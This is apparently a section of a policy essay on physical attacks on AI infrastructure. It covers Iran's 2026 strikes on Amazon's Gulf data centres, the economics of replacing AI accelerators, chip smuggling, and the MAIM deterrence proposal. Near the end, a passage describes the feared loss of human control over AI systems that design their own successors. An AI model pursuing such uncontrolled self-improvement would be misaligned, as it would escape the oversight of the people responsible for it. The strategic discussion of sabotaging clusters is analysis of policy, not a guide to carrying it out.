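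Secrecy probably made it easier for Iran to avoid using open force in 2020 and 2021, but only because it already wanted to avoid it. The claim that covert attacks limit escalation is also weaker if escalation includes steps towards a bomb. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% within a week of the blackout, while Zarif was still withholding judgement on who had caused it.

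## What happened to the data centres that Iran struck in 2026?

Iran's open retaliation reached commercial data centres on 1 March, the second day of the 2026 war. Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's division for renting out computing power and storage over the internet. Tom's Hardware reported that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale. In mid-November, neither the UAE region nor the Bahrain region was back in normal service.

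### The damage

Amazon at first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at a UAE site, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. A day later, in a statement reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), it said that drones had directly struck two UAE sites and that another had landed close to its site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon declined to answer questions beyond its status page, according to The Stack, a technology news site, so most of what is known about the damage comes from a few short posts.

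Amazon designs its cloud to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three groups of data centres, called availability zones. The zones are far enough apart that a local accident should not affect two of them, but within 100 km of each other so they can share work. In AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, says that losing a single data centre would be "relatively unimportant", but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

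In the UAE, the drones disrupted two of the three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services depended on the other two, and for a time customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*. Rented servers, file storage, databases and the website customers use to manage them worked badly or not at all. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking and payment services suffered outages.

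### Iran's reasons and Iran's claims

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the March strikes and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). They gave a different reason for each later attack. On 2 April they said they had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain in retaliation for the "assassinations" of Iranians (Xinhua, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). In July they linked another attack on Bahrain to American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in south-western Iran (W.Media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026).

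Mehr, an Iranian news agency, argued more generally in November that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims loses the immunity of a civilian building. A civilian building can lose its protection under the laws of war if it contributes effectively to military action, but that has to be true of the particular building. The published statements about Amazon described no military work at the Gulf sites.

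The evidence for the attacks varies a great deal.

| Date in 2026 | Iran's claim | What others said |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | It struck Amazon's sites | Amazon confirmed damage at three sites |
| 2 April | It destroyed Amazon's centre in Bahrain | Amazon later said that a second Bahrain zone was disrupted in April |
| 2 April | It hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai | Dubai denied it |
| 21 July | Cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain | No confirmation |

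Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reported the two April claims and added that Bahrain had confirmed a hit on Batelco, a telecoms company that works with Amazon. For July, Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent verification and no comment from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States.

There are reasons to doubt the July claim, or at least its importance. The Guards had already announced in April that Amazon's Bahrain centre was destroyed, so either that announcement was exaggerated or the July missiles were aimed at a different building. Amazon had also moved its operations off the site by July, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026). When Amazon explained in September why it could not restore Bahrain, it mentioned the March damage and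 the April disruption but nothing in July. Missiles may well have landed there in July, but they would have hit a data centre that was no longer in use.

### From "many hours" to never

Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which copies Amazon's status posts, shows that the company first expected recovery in Bahrain to take "many hours" and then "at least a day". By the evening of 2 March it warned that recovery in both Bahrain and the UAE would be prolonged, and by the end of April it expected recovery to take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore access to anything held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones.

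Amazon's software fixes let customers in the UAE store and read new files within days, but full access to older files depended on repairing the damaged equipment. Six months after the strikes, more than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and only five in each had been restored, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Sentivel's copy of 18 November still listed both regions under "Major outage". Amazon has promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027.

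In its first posts, Amazon gave some reasons for the delay: engineers had to repair the buildings, cooling and power systems, and the company had to consult the authorities and check that staff could work safely. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech account of the repairs, adds that the fighting kept interrupting them. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and another fire broke out at a site there on 1 April. The article also says the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to deliver. That is plausible, but the article inferred it from shipping costs, and Amazon has not said so. Amazon may also have seen little reason to hurry repairs within range of Iranian drones when most of its customers there had already left.

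Neither Amazon nor the reporters who followed the repairs blamed a shortage of chips. Nobody seems to have published the number of processors lost. The closest figures come from an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained and Centrum.cz described. At the worst-hit UAE site, 14 racks (cabinets) of rented servers were out of operation and the attack had affected five more. Those figures don't show how many of the servers were beyond repair or whether any contained AI accelerators. They are also probably incomplete, since 19 racks could hardly hold all the data that Amazon later gave up on. The site's location is uncertain too, because Centrum.cz puts it in Dubai, while the Wall Street Journal article places the damaged facility in Abu Dhabi.

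Amazon's repair took much longer than the four and a half months Iran needed after the 2021 blackout, but Iran had spare centrifuges and an underground hall that was still standing. Amazon had to repair damaged buildings during a war, and it could earn money elsewhere in the meantime. The length of its outage is therefore weak evidence of how fast an owner could rebuild a data centre it urgently needed.

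### Who lost data

Most customers restored their services in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, moved its services overnight and announced the next day that they were fully restored, according to Centrum.cz.

Customers who had kept everything in Bahrain were worse off. Amazon recommended in March that they move, and most did before the April disruption made the region unavailable. MongoDB, a database company that runs its service on Amazon's cloud, told its customers in May that they could not recover data held only in Bahrain (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). In September Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" for the data that customers had not moved in time, and explained that the damage had exceeded what services spread over several zones could withstand.

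The law had made it harder for some customers to prepare. Gulf governments require companies to keep sensitive data inside the country, so storing a copy abroad might have been illegal. After the strikes, the UAE allowed some organisations to move data out of the country while Amazon worked on repairs. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs proposes that governments keep copies of critical data outside the region but under their own legal control (Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*).

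### How far this applies to AI clusters

Iran hit ordinary cloud sites, where thousands of customers run mostly separate programs. A bank that moves its payment system to Europe needs only a small share of a data centre there. The owner of an AI cluster could move its single task only to another cluster with enough free accelerators. An owner with copies of the model elsewhere would not have to start again, but might have nowhere to continue. An attack that closed a large AI cluster for eight months could therefore harm its owner more than the March strikes harmed most of Amazon's customers.

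AI sites are also bigger and more expensive. According to the Wall Street Journal article, each gigawatt of AI capacity costs an estimated $50 billion or more, mostly for chips, and the sites' size makes them easier targets.

Iran also wanted everyone to know about its attacks, unlike the saboteurs of Natanz. It claimed them while it was already at war with the United States, so Amazon's customers and insurers knew who was responsible. The strikes offer no evidence about whether a government would secretly damage a rival's data centre in peacetime, or whether the owner would notice.

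Moving work abroad has limits even for cloud services. In October, Reuters reported that Iran's armed forces had drawn up plans to hit undersea cables in the Gulf if the American and Israeli strikes resumed (EnterpriseAM's *Masdar buys one of Greece’s largest solar projects*). Schneider warns that companies would struggle to move their services to another country if they lost data centres and cables together. He expects service would then be poor for weeks or months but thinks a complete loss of connection is unlikely (24h's *Iran đang nắm trong tay “quân bài quyền lực đáng sợ*).

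### What the Gulf states changed

The most ambitious AI project in the region is a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42 with American partners. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the first phase, Stargate UAE, as a potential target and showed a map of the construction site. The location was not public, but two people told Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is close to Al Dhafra air base, which hosts American troops.

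In September, six people familiar with the UAE's AI data centre plan told Reuters that the country was revising it after the Iranian attacks (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The original design put everything on one site of 26 square kilometres. The new one would probably spread the data centres across the country and put some underground, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, perhaps inside mountains in the north. Officials were also considering interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to final or what it would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

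Iran had likewise chosen a mountain for its new centrifuge workshop after the 2020 explosion. Spreading out is harder for an AI project than for a workshop, because accelerators training one large model work best close together. Distance matters less for chips that mainly answer users' requests, which can go to any site with room. Stargate UAE seems to be meant largely for answering requests. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says it will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models.

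Stargate UAE's one-gigawatt first phase is going ahead with some added protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026. Builders elsewhere in the Gulf have also carried on. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports no broad stoppages across more than $100 billion of major AI projects, although insurance has become much more expensive. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. Despite the strikes, Washington in July allowed G42 and its cloud company, Core42, to buy advanced American chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027 (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war*, 2026).

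New commitments are less certain. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, which Emirati and American officials had presented as the Abu Dhabi campus's first tenant, still had not signed a lease, though OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress". Gok also thinks the war may not be the main obstacle, since the Gulf's data centres still have to find enough customers.

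Protecting data centres raises their cost. Jamming equipment and nets to catch drones are relatively cheap, but interceptor systems and underground halls are not. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets" and that hardening them is expensive. He opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf before the war, so the attacks support a case he was already making. Operators could also stock spare parts, as Iran did with its old centrifuges, but spare AI accelerators would cost far more than spare pumps or transformers.

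Oracle plans several more data centres over six months in the region, where it already operates in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. One of its executives would not say where they will be, so that no "bad actors" could work it out (EnterpriseAM's *UAE SMEs are borrowing again, but the conflict’s squeeze isn’t over*). Iran's map of Stargate UAE suggests that secrecy may not work for long with a site the size of an AI campus. In late October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, also threatened the governments and investors behind such sites, announcing a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone in the region who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran accuses of helping its enemies.

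## Are AI accelerators as hard to replace as centrifuges?

AI accelerators are much harder to make than centrifuges. Iran refilled its damaged cascades in 2021 with spare machines and later installed some 12,000 advanced ones, most of which it had made itself. Almost every owner of an AI cluster would have to buy replacements, and nearly all of them come from a few factories. But those factories produce accelerators by the million, so as long as they keep delivering, an owner could recover faster than Iran did.

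The usual unit for comparing chips is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A Google chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations therefore counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit serves much the same purpose as the SWU for centrifuges, but it measures rated performance, so it overstates what the machines achieve in practice, as did the outputs Iran quoted for its centrifuges.

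| | Iran's centrifuges | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Iran, at first from a copied Pakistani design | Mostly American designers and Taiwanese factories |
| Can owners make their own? | Yes, after about two decades of smuggling and practice | No, though China partly can |
| Number | Nearly 22,000 installed in June 2025 | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 |
| Price of one machine | Not reliably known | About $40,000 for a leading Nvidia chip |
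| Concentration | Three declared plants, with about 15,000 machines in one of them | 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's computing power in late 2025 |
| Useful life | Years if left running, but up to 10% of IR-1s broke each year | Several years, though the exact figure is disputed |
| Output that survives the machine | Enriched uranium | Trained models |

### Who can make them

Nvidia designs its accelerators and pays other companies to make them. Each accelerator needs a logic die, which does the calculating, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the die data, and packaging that joins the two. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced dies and does the packaging for the leading designers. Taiwan produces virtually all of the chips needed to train and run the world's leading AI models, according to an article in Lawfare.

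Iran's first centrifuges were poor copies, but a cascade of poor machines still enriches uranium, and Iran could improve them while they ran. Poor chips are useful too, and the Chinese company Huawei sells them in large numbers. To make better ones, a country needs lithography machines, which print the circuits, and American export controls keep the most advanced of these out of China. Epoch AI expects China to have its own only after 2030. Until then, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, will probably fit about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

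*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, compares AI chips with uranium because states that controlled uranium could limit who got nuclear weapons. That comparison suits the paper's argument about tracking chips and stopping smugglers, but centrifuges are a better comparison for judging the cost of losing chips. A centrifuge plant uses up its uranium, while an accelerator, like a centrifuge, keeps working until it breaks or its owner retires it.

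### Numbers, cost and concentration

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025 and will ship 5.9 million in 2026. At the 2026 rate, Nvidia ships as many chips every day and a half as Iran had centrifuges in June 2025. Google's supply has also grown quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

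A leading Nvidia chip, the B300, costs roughly $40,000, and the servers, buildings and cooling add a good deal more. In mid-2026 the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and had cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

The largest sites grow so fast that a different one takes the lead every few months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers some 500 systems, reports that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months since 2019, with half the growth from using more chips and half from better ones. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, built in Tennessee by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion. Its successor, Colossus 2, was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, according to Epoch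 AI. New Carlisle had more electrical capacity in November, with 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946 (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*).

Iran kept about 15,000 of its nearly 22,000 centrifuges in one underground plant. The world's accelerators are far more spread out. The 13 large American sites covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had a total of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15% of all those delivered at the time. Ownership is more concentrated than location, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

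A single developer can be almost as exposed as Iran was. Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's computing use, combined with its figures for individual sites, suggest that one leading developer had about two fifths of its computing power in one place in December 2025, though the true share could have been anywhere from a quarter to more than half. Losing that site would have removed less than 3% of the world's running accelerators but would have been a very serious loss for the developer.

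### Useful life and surviving output

An IR-1 centrifuge that breaks apart can destroy its neighbours and fill the pipes with metal dust. An accelerator has no rotor, so when one fails it normally just stops, and the operator can replace it. Epoch AI says that the chips generally last several years but that the exact figure is disputed. Retirements currently have little effect on the world's stock, because most of it was sold in the last two years. They would matter much more if sales stopped.

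Trained models are like Iran's enriched uranium in that they preserve work the machines have already done. An owner can keep copies of a model in several countries at almost no cost, which makes it harder to destroy than a stock of uranium. A model is also easier to steal, and Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to guard the files as states guard other sensitive information. But unlike uranium enriched to 90%, which no longer needs a centrifuge, a model needs accelerators every time somebody uses it.

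A new cluster also needs a great deal of electricity, which Pilz and colleagues expected to limit growth more than the supply of chips or money would.

### How much time a loss costs when computing power is growing

Computing power has grown by a roughly constant factor each year, so calculating the delay from an attack on AI accelerators requires logarithms rather than the simple division that gave Stuxnet's delay.

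Suppose an owner has computing power C, and it multiplies by a factor g every year. An attack destroys a fraction f, leaving C(1 − f). If growth continues in proportion to what is left, the owner has C(1 − f)gᵗ after t years, and gets back to C when (1 − f)gᵗ = 1. Solving for t gives

t = −ln(1 − f) / ln(g)

The owner also reaches every later level t years late, so t is the setback as well as the recovery time.

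A reasonable value for g is 2.5. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. This measures new chips, not the total installed, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. Recent totals are consistent with this rate. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia alone was expected to add about 23 million in 2026.

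Alternatively, the owner's deliveries may not depend on how many chips it has left. If they continue on the old schedule, computing power after t years is C(gᵗ − f), and the owner is back at C when gᵗ = 1 + f. The table gives both versions for g = 2.5 and for a much slower rate of 1.1. The smaller loss, 11.5%, is the share of Iran's installed centrifuges that Stuxnet probably broke.

| Share lost | Growth factor per year | Recovery if growth depends on what is left | Recovery if deliveries continue on the old schedule |
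|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 2.5 | 7 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 2.5 | 9 months | 5 months |
| 11.5% | 1.1 | 15 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 1.1 | 7 years | 4 years |

When a stock of accelerators is growing fast, the existing delivery schedule also shortens the delay over time. An owner that lost half its accelerators would return to its original level about five months late but reach 2.5 times that level only about two and a half months late, because the loss would by then be small compared with its total stock.

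Which version fits better depends on how the owner pays for its chips. A company that buys chips with earnings from the ones it already runs would be closer to the proportional version. Most large buyers order far ahead and can raise money from investors, so they would be closer to the old schedule. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and a loss at one site would not cancel that commitment.

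By either version, a loss that is small for the world can be large for its owner. By the proportional formula, the loss would have set back the developer with two fifths of its computing power in one place by about six and a half months, and the world's total by about 12 days.

Iran's enrichment capacity grew more slowly. In its fastest period of growth, from November 2021 to June 2025, it rose about fivefold, or 1.6 times a year. At that rate, losing half its capacity would have set Iran back about a year and a half, twice as long as the same loss would set back the owner of a cluster growing 2.5 times a year. Iran repaired the damage from the 2021 blackout much faster than this calculation suggests because it had spare machines.

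The formula depends on several assumptions that may not hold:

- *Growth stays constant.* A period of rapid growth can end, and the 2.5 is already well below the rate of 2023.
- *The owner has somewhere to put new chips.* If an attack wrecks the building as well, deliveries pile up until the owner repairs it or finds another. Amazon's unfinished repairs in the Gulf show that this can take more than six months.
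- *The owner cannot speed up its orders.* If it can pay to move up the queue, it recovers faster, though somebody else then waits longer.
- *H100-equivalents measure what matters.* Memory and the links between chips also limit how well a cluster runs AI agents. By a measure that takes these into account, capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times (Epoch AI). At 4.6, losing half would cost about five and a half months.

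### If new chips stopped arriving

The setback grows quickly as deliveries slow down. Losing half of a cluster sets its owner back nine months when computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year (g = 2.5), 1.7 years at a factor of 1.5, and just over three years at a factor of 1.25. At g = 1, ln(g) is zero and the formula has no finite value, because no computing power is added and the owner never recovers the loss.

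If supply is frozen, therefore, lost accelerators cannot be replaced. Attacks would also add to the losses from ordinary wear. If a tenth of the remaining accelerators failed each year (an assumed rate, taken from the IR-1), half would be gone in six and a half years even without an attack. An attack that destroyed 11.5% of them would leave the owner with as many as it would otherwise have had about 14 months later. Owners would presumably keep old chips running much longer than they do now, because they could not get better ones.

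Iran seemed to be in a similar position in 2011, when it was short of special steel, but it escaped partly by learning to make better centrifuges. Most countries that own accelerators cannot do the same, because they make neither the dies nor the memory and could not start within a few years. Even the United States depends on Taiwan, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making advanced chips domestically to secure the American supply.

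A war over Taiwan is the most likely cause of a worldwide freeze. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that fighting would probably destroy much of the island's chip industry. According to the post, China probably could not rebuild that industry after a victory, so the main effect would be that everyone lost access to Taiwanese production. Chinese factories would suffer less, because it is hard to stop them without bombing them. The argument in Lawfare suggests that the danger may be growing, because American export controls have increasingly cut China off from Taiwanese chips, and many people have thought that China's need for those chips would make it hesitate to attack.

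Such a war would harm China too, since its economy uses chips of every kind. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. For AI accelerators alone, a freeze in supply would at first favour whoever had the most. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Epoch AI), a ratio of roughly seven to one. If half of the American share were then destroyed, the ratio would fall to less than four to one, and the United States could not buy replacements.

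Lesser disruptions have not come close to stopping the supply. In April 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz closed, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis there could slow data centre construction but probably would not derail it. A sharp slowdown is more likely than a complete freeze. By the formula, though, a slowdown to 10% growth a year would be almost as bad for an owner that has lost half its chips, because recovery would take about seven years, longer than many of the surviving chips would last.

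### Hoarded spares

Iran had spare IR-1 centrifuges in 2021 only because the 2015 nuclear deal had taken them out of service. It had not bought them as insurance, and they cost almost nothing to keep.

Accelerators are worse to store than centrifuges. At $40,000 each, 100,000 spares would cost $4 billion, earn nothing and become outdated. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, so a chip stored for two years would do about 40% of the work of a new one. An IR-1 centrifuge from 2015 still did the work of an IR-1 in 2021. In a freeze, stored chips would not become outdated because there would be no newer ones, but an owner would have to buy them before the freeze, when they look like a waste of money.

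Chips that have been sold but not yet installed could serve as spares. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold. If a new chip takes three months to bring into service, as Epoch AI assumed, about 16 million of them were running and the other four million or so were in warehouses, on lorries or in unfinished buildings. The uninstalled chips equal a quarter of the working stock, but they have owners who are waiting for them. An owner that lost a cluster could get them only by outbidding others or with a government's help.

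Huawei is the best evidence of how much a stockpile can help. Across 2024 and 2025 it stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign memory and unfinished chips. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that the last of the stockpile will go into chips made in 2026. The stockpile gave Huawei about two years of higher production, but the company still needs a new source.

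### Smuggling

Iran smuggled in steel and components that its technicians still had to turn into centrifuges, whereas a smuggled accelerator is a finished machine. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the AI computing power in China.

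These numbers are necessarily rough. The researchers estimated the total in two ways, from chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers and from what sellers in China offered, and the results overlapped. In the largest case, the United States indicted employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Trade statistics also suggest diversion. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

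A country cut off by export controls could replace a modest loss by smuggling. Smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, by the same estimate. If China lost 11.5% of its roughly two million, smuggling at that pace would replace them in about six months. Replacing half would take more than two years. But in a worldwide freeze on chip production, every smuggled chip would come out of another country's stock, and owners would watch their chips much more closely than they do now.

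Legal buyers compete in a similar way when factories are full. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says sales to China can delay American customers by using up chips already in stock or by taking factory capacity that would have made chips for Americans. An owner replacing chips destroyed in an attack would delay other buyers in the same ways. The owner might recover quickly, but the world would still be short by the number of chips destroyed.

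### Domestic chips

China is the test case for whether a country can make its own accelerators. US export controls have restricted its supply of advanced chips since October 2022 but never cut it off. Washington tightened the controls a year later but has since wavered. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia developed for China, and in July it allowed sales again, after which China itself restricted imports. On 8 December the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the much stronger H200, a decision McGuire opposed in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

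Huawei has filled part of the gap. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they will have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Memory limits production, as bellows steel did for Iran. About a third of the chips will use foreign memory, either smuggled or from the shrinking stockpile. Half will use a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

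These figures give a rough idea of how fast China could recover without foreign parts. The chips with Chinese memory come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, a quarter of the two million or so China had at the end of 2025. With growth of 25% a year, losing half the stock would set China back just over three years. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output might be around 1% of Nvidia's if the slower memory proved unsuitable and China could rely only on its own high-bandwidth memory. At 2026 levels, that would be about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or growth of little more than 10%, and losing half the stock would set China back more than six years.

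Estimates like these can be wrong, as the Institute's were about Iran's steel and carbon fibre, and China has far more industry and money than Iran. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028. Its forecast that Huawei will remain three to four years behind depends more on lithography, a constraint with no obvious way around it within the decade. The forecast would also hold if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced in 2028, because Huawei would still make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

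China's domestic chips already do useful work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs entirely on Huawei's chips, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. That is roughly $79,000 per H100-equivalent, more than 1.5 times the figure at New Carlisle. Because the data centre uses Huawei's 910C, it probably contains foreign memory too. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that those chips had done some of the training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" can mean the compute-heavy first stage or the much lighter work that follows, and Huawei did not say which.

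### Rented computing power

An owner that cannot replace its chips may be able to use somebody else's. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent almost all of the chips they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Iran did not have this option because no country would have enriched uranium to 60% for it.

Developers could rent many other accelerators, or governments could commandeer them. The five largest developers used about six million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (Epoch AI), less than two fifths of those running worldwide. The rest were used to recommend videos, serve smaller companies or do other work that a government might consider less urgent. A developer that lost a site could in principle move to these machines within weeks, though it would need enough of them in one place for its largest training runs. It could continue serious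 work without a record-breaking site, since by the same estimates a million H100-equivalents is enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

Renting helps countries less than it helps companies. Chinese firms can generally rent accelerators abroad under current American rules, subject to checks on who they are and how they use the chips. The United States could end that in a crisis, and most of the large cloud companies are American. In a worldwide freeze, renting would also have the same limit as smuggling, because one user could gain chips only if another gave them up.

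### More efficient algorithms

Better software lets a cluster do more with its remaining chips, even without replacements. If improvements halved the computing power needed for a task every year, an owner that had lost half its accelerators would be back to its previous output after one year. The same formula applies, with the yearly gain in efficiency in place of the growth in chips.

Efficiency has recently improved much faster than that for some purposes. Epoch AI reports that the price of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. This price drop overstates what software alone could do in a freeze, because it also reflects better chips and competition among sellers. Still, it suggests that a developer who permanently lost chips might eventually recover the lost ability without replacing them.

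Centrifuges offer far less room for this. Iran got more uranium out of each working machine in 2010, but physics fixes the separative work needed for a kilogram of enriched uranium, and an operator can reduce that work only by wasting more of the feed.

Better algorithms make up for less of the loss when the owner is competing with a rival. If both sides use the same improvements, the one that lost half its chips stays at half its former strength relative to the other. It may also find improvements more slowly, because experiments take a lot of computing power. In 2024 most of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments, not to final training runs. An owner short of accelerators would have to choose between running its existing models and looking for better ones. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users,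 so a company with the same split that lost half its chips and kept serving all its users would have almost nothing left for research.

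## Would states sabotage each other's AI clusters as Natanz was sabotaged?

A government that fears a rival's AI has to decide whether attacking the rival's cluster would gain enough time to be worth the risk of a counterattack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would decide it was, and that they would deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, at the time. Their critics expect the threats either to fail or to start a war.

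### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about superintelligence, which they define as AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They argue that a state with sole control of it could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate all the others and even make their nuclear arsenals useless. They think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. If the leading state lost control of those systems, its rivals would be in danger too. A rival that expected such a project would therefore have reason to stop it, even if it trusted the people in charge.

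"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible responses to a rival's bid for AI dominance as a ladder. A state might begin with covert operations that degrade the rival's training runs, go on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Moving up one step at a time gives the rival several chances to back down. If each side expects this response, both should be deterred from seeking dominance.

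In 2023, before MAIM was proposed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and said its members should be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that violated it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives its author's views and not the institute's, starts from this proposal. Yudkowsky wanted force to uphold an agreement, whereas the simplest form of MAIM needs no agreement because each state would act for its own security.

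Hendrycks and his co-authors think mutual sabotage would arise without any plan but could easily get out of control. To keep it stable, they want states to tell one another which projects they would not tolerate and how they would escalate. They also want data centres built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and advise against hardening AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. States would also need inspections or other evidence to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

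The name MAIM deliberately echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published in September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described the parallel as a teaching aid. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks a project before it succeeds, which they compared to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They also claimed less for MAIM than for MAD, since it would need to work only for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

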